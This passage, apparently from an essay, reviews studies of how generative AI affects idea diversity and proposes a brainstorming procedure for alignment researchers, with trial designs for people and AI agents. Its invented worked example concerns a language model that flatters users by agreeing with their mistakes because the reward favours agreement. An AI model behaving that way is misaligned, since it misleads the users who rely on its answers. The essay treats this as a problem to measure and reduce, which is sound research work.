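Early studies found both benefits and drawbacks. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a May 2023 experiment in which 60 people with some experience of visual design had 20 minutes to sketch avatars for a chatbot. Everyone first saw an example with 14 distinctive features. People who could use the image generator Midjourney copied more of those features than people who worked unaided. Google's image search had almost as large an effect, so the problem was not specific to AI. The Midjourney users also seemed to make fewer and less varied sketches, though the evidence for this was weaker. Some of them moved from copying the example to copying the AI's pictures, which the researchers call fixation displacement.

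In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some could request up to five story ideas from GPT-4, and readers rated their stories 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than those of unaided writers. The least creative writers gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing. Stories by writers with access to AI ideas were also more alike, by about a tenth of the range of similarity among unaided stories. If alignment researchers resemble the more creative writers, they could lose variety without gaining quality.

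Kumar (2024) and three co-authors ran experiments with 1,100 people and found that help from a model improved people's work while they were using it but might hinder their creativity when they later worked alone.

Later results are just as mixed. Sun (2025), in *How and for whom using generative AI affects creativity*, reports from a field experiment that AI help made employees more creative, mostly those who monitored their own thinking. A laboratory experiment in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* found large gains when designers used AI to generate ideas, though the effect depended on their expertise. But Carichon and colleagues cite Cheng and Zhang's *Inspiration booster or creative fixation?* (2025) as evidence that models produce too many conventional ideas, especially on complex tasks. A meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *Divergent creativity in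 humans and large language models*, found that people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, although they had an advantage in creating content.

How a model helps may explain some of these differences. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 people to find new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. In three of five groups, participants first wrote an idea alone. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the idea in one group, offered suggestions in another, and in the third supplied facts and an analogy from another field before asking questions. The fourth group had an ordinary chatbot, and the fifth had no AI. Four specialists from a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas.

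| How the model helped | Quality compared with no AI, car parts (SD) | Quality compared with no AI, student products (SD) | Diversity score, car parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, an analogy and questions | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.379 |
| Suggestions | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.333 |
| Rewriting the idea once | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.309 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.378 |
| No AI | – | – | 0.343 |

The student products come from a second experiment with 640 people. In both experiments, only the questions and the rewriting clearly improved quality, and rewriting led to less varied ideas than questions did. The other diversity results differed between the two tasks. In the second experiment, people who answered questions had less varied ideas than people who used an ordinary chatbot, and suggestions led to more variety than rewriting. The advantage of questions is therefore better established for quality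 than for variety. The group that answered questions also received an analogy, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the questions themselves.

### Whether it matters who goes first

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, tested the order directly by asking 60 people to think of arguments for a health claim. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the others had to write at least three ideas before they could open it. The second group's final ideas overlapped less with the model's, by 0.75 SD, though some of this difference was inevitable because they already had three ideas of their own. They also felt a stronger sense of authorship over their work. They listed more ideas (5.6 compared with 3.9), but that difference could be due to chance. The diversity of ideas did not differ significantly between the groups, and nobody rated quality.

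Writing down your own idea first also doesn't prevent a model from making it more like other people's. In the first experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants whose ideas the model rewrote had started with their own, but the rewritten ideas were more alike than the originals. In a sample of 20 of these conversations, 90% of participants accepted the new version without developing it further.

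*How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (2025) found a similar pattern among writers. Sessions in which the person and the AI built on each other's ideas produced the most new ideas. Sessions led by the person produced nearly as many, and those led by the AI produced the fewest. But participants chose how to work, so the more motivated ones may simply have contributed more. An assistant's questions also can't help someone who doesn't try to answer them, and some people just turned the questions into sentences to paste into their text.

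### The procedure

In the steps below, "tested" means an experiment compared the step with an alternative, "inferred" means related experiments support it, and "guess" means it rests mainly on reasoning. Only the experiments behind steps 3 and 7 used alignment problems.

1. Write at least three ideas alone before opening a model or reading a colleague's list. *Tested.* This keeps some ideas independent of the model's, but nobody has shown that it leads to better ones.

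2. Describe the problem in one sentence, as you currently see it, and list the assumptions behind that sentence. *Guess.* People need a stated description before they can deliberately change it, but no experiment has isolated this step.

3. Give each person or model session a different broad direction, such as changing the training data or examining the model's internal activity. *Tested, with conflicting results.* Directed agents did better in one study, but in another the extra variety from different starting ideas soon disappeared.

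4. When the first ideas run out, apply a few perspective shifts. *Inferred.* According to research described in *Sparking creativity*, distant examples hurt people while their ideas were still flowing but not once they were stuck. Ask the model for facts, questions or cases from other fields, and develop the ideas yourself. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), participants likewise preferred hints on request to complete ideas early on, although a preference is not evidence of better results.

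5. List the ideas as short titles, make the titles more different from each other, and only then develop them. *Tested for language models.* The experiments by Deng and colleagues found that this increased the variety of models' product ideas but not of people's.

6. Ask someone who did not produce the ideas to judge them without knowing who or what did. *Inferred.* Groups tend to judge their own ideas poorly, and a model may be no better. In a 2025 experiment, Desdevises found that ChatGPT-4o had trouble telling original ideas from conventional ones.

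7. For each idea that remains, write down the cheapest result that would rule it out, and run that test first. *Inferred.* In development runs by Wen and colleagues, agents that were free to test an idea's main assumption first did better than agents with a fixed workflow.

The last finding is also a reason not to make AI agents follow all seven steps in order. An agent probably needs only a broad direction, a measure of success and permission to choose its own experiments.

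Team members should keep their lists separate until step 5 and then share everything. The agents in Wen and colleagues' development runs did best when each could browse a local copy of all the findings. Keyword searches worked less well because an agent had to know what to look for. A shared folder of short notes, including failed ideas, could give people the same advantage.

### When to stop shifting and go deeper

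Each further round of ideas adds less than the one before. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten independent ideas is about 1.54 standard deviations above average, and the best of twenty is about 1.87 above. The second ten therefore add 0.33 standard deviations if the team judges ideas perfectly, and less if it doesn't. As calculated earlier, a team that judges poorly can gain more from better judgement than from more ideas, so a few quick tests may help more than another list.

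A reasonable rule, though only a guess, is to stop shifting perspectives when a new shift produces no idea that needs a new test. If the latest three ideas would all fail for the same reason as an earlier idea, the team should test whether that reason holds.

Going deeper includes finding out why a test failed. Wen and colleagues point out that a method can score badly because its training became unstable, which a change of settings may fix. A search based only on scores might drop the whole approach, whereas a researcher or agent who reads the training logs can fix the problem and try again. If the main assumption is false, more fixes won't help, and the team should return to its list of assumptions and try another shift.

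### A worked session on the flattering model

The following example is invented and is not evidence that the procedure works. A team wants to stop a language model from agreeing with users' mistakes. It describes the problem as "Raters prefer agreement, so the reward teaches the model to agree." This description assumes that the reward is the cause, and the team also assumes that the remedy must change the model's training. Its first ideas are a penalty for agreement, a larger penalty and better-trained raters. These all rest on the same two assumptions, so the team tries one shift of each kind.

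The team begins by describing a component without mentioning its usual purpose. A reward model, for example, is a network that turns text into a number, so it can measure flattery as well as train a model. The team could use it to score the same wrong answer twice, once after a neutral question and once after a question in which the user favours that answer. The gap between the scores estimates how much the reward rises when an answer agrees with the user, and the team could subtract that gap during training. They can first check for a gap on 200 questions without training anything, and a gap near zero would rule the idea out.

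Next, the team reverses an assumption. If rewarding agreement causes flattery, perhaps training should reward disagreement. The team can reject this idea without running an experiment. Suppose users state an opinion on 100 yes-or-no questions and are right about 70 of them. A model that always agrees gets 70 right, and one that always disagrees gets 30. The second model's answers depend on the user's opinion just as much as the first's, and users could get the answer they wanted by claiming to believe the opposite. Working through the idea still shows that the team's tests should include users who are right.

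The third shift takes the user's viewpoint. Someone who asks "It's B, isn't it?" can't tell whether a yes means that B is correct or that the model agrees with everyone. The model could answer the question with and without the user's opinion, and tell the user when the answers differ. This requires no change to training, though it roughly doubles the computation required. The team could test this on 200 questions with known answers. The warning is worth showing only if the model is wrong more often when its two answers differ.

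For the last shift, the team borrows from quality checks on medical laboratories, in which organisers send out samples whose contents they already know to find out which laboratories measure accurately. The team could similarly plant pairs of answers in which the flattering one is known to be wrong, then give less weight to raters who choose it. This wouldn't work if nearly every rater chose the flattering answer, since there would be too few accurate raters to rely on. Fifty planted pairs would probably be enough to find out whether that is the case.

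Three ideas remain, but two of them depend on the reward being at fault. Yang and colleagues found that most flattery was already present before preference training in the models they studied, so those two ideas could easily fail together. An outside judge might therefore recommend measuring the reward gap first, because that test needs the fewest resources and a gap near zero would count against both ideas. If the gap is large, the team should stop shifting perspectives and work out how much to subtract; otherwise, it can turn to the double answer. Either way, it should search the literature before training anything, because any of these ideas may already exist.

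### A trial with alignment researchers

A fair trial would randomly assign alignment researchers to use the procedure or to an active control. Both groups would have the same problem, language model and amount of time. The control group would receive equally long instructions with general research advice and a request to keep listing ideas. Each researcher would then choose one idea to put forward.

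A language model could rewrite all the ideas in a common style, as in the study by Si and colleagues, so that raters couldn't recognise the procedure from the wording. At least four experts would rate each idea without knowing which group it came from. Other researchers or AI agents would then carry out two ideas from each person's list, the one the person chose and one drawn at random, each with a fixed budget, and score them on an audit that neither group had seen. If the procedure improved the chosen ideas but not the random ones, it probably helped people select ideas, or made their ideas vary more in quality, without raising the average.

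The main obstacle is the number of participants. A trial with two equal groups needs about 350 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 SD. For an effect of 0.10 SD, it needs about 3,140. Technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers in 2025, so the smaller trial would need more than half the field, and the larger one would need over five times as many people as the field has.

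Unreliable ratings increase the number of people a trial needs. The averaged ratings in the first study by Maier and colleagues had a reliability of 0.60, where 1 means no random error. At that reliability, a true effect of 0.30 SD would look like 0.23 SD, and the trial would need about 290 people per group. Having everyone first work on another problem with a plain request could reduce the number. If scores on the two problems correlate at 0.50, adjusting for the first score would cut the original requirement from 175 people per group to about 131.

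Carrying out the ideas could take even more effort than recruiting the participants. Researchers in the earlier execution study spent an average of 103 hours on each idea. At that rate, 350 ideas would take about 36,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work for one person. Using problems that allow a half-hour training test would avoid most of this work, but researchers already know how to measure those problems.

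A more realistic trial might recruit 60 people per group through several training programmes. It would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.51 SD, and smaller effects would be harder to detect. The trial could therefore miss a useful benefit, so the organisers should report the estimate with its margin of error (about ±0.36 SD), even if the result is not statistically significant, so that later trials can add to it.

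### Why AI agents are easier to test

A new agent session has no memory of earlier ones, so an experimenter can run the same model with and without the procedure, whereas people can't forget a technique once they have learned it. Agents can also carry out their own ideas, and they cost much less than people. The agents studied by Wen and colleagues cost about $22 per hour, including computing. At that price, 350 separate six-hour runs would cost about $46,000, and 3,140 runs about $414,000. Agents in different runs must not share findings, because one lucky discovery could then affect many results.

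An experimenter could also find out which optional steps matter by giving each of the 350 runs a random half of them, with every step appearing in 175 runs. The same data would then give an estimate of each step's effect. Dividing the runs among the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied would show whether a step helps with more than one kind of problem.

However, 350 runs of one model share the same knowledge and tendencies, so their results may not hold for another model, let alone for people. It would make sense to repeat the experiment with several models, then test the one or two most helpful steps on researchers. The human trial would still need as many people to detect an effect of a given size, but its few participants would not be testing steps that had already failed with agents.
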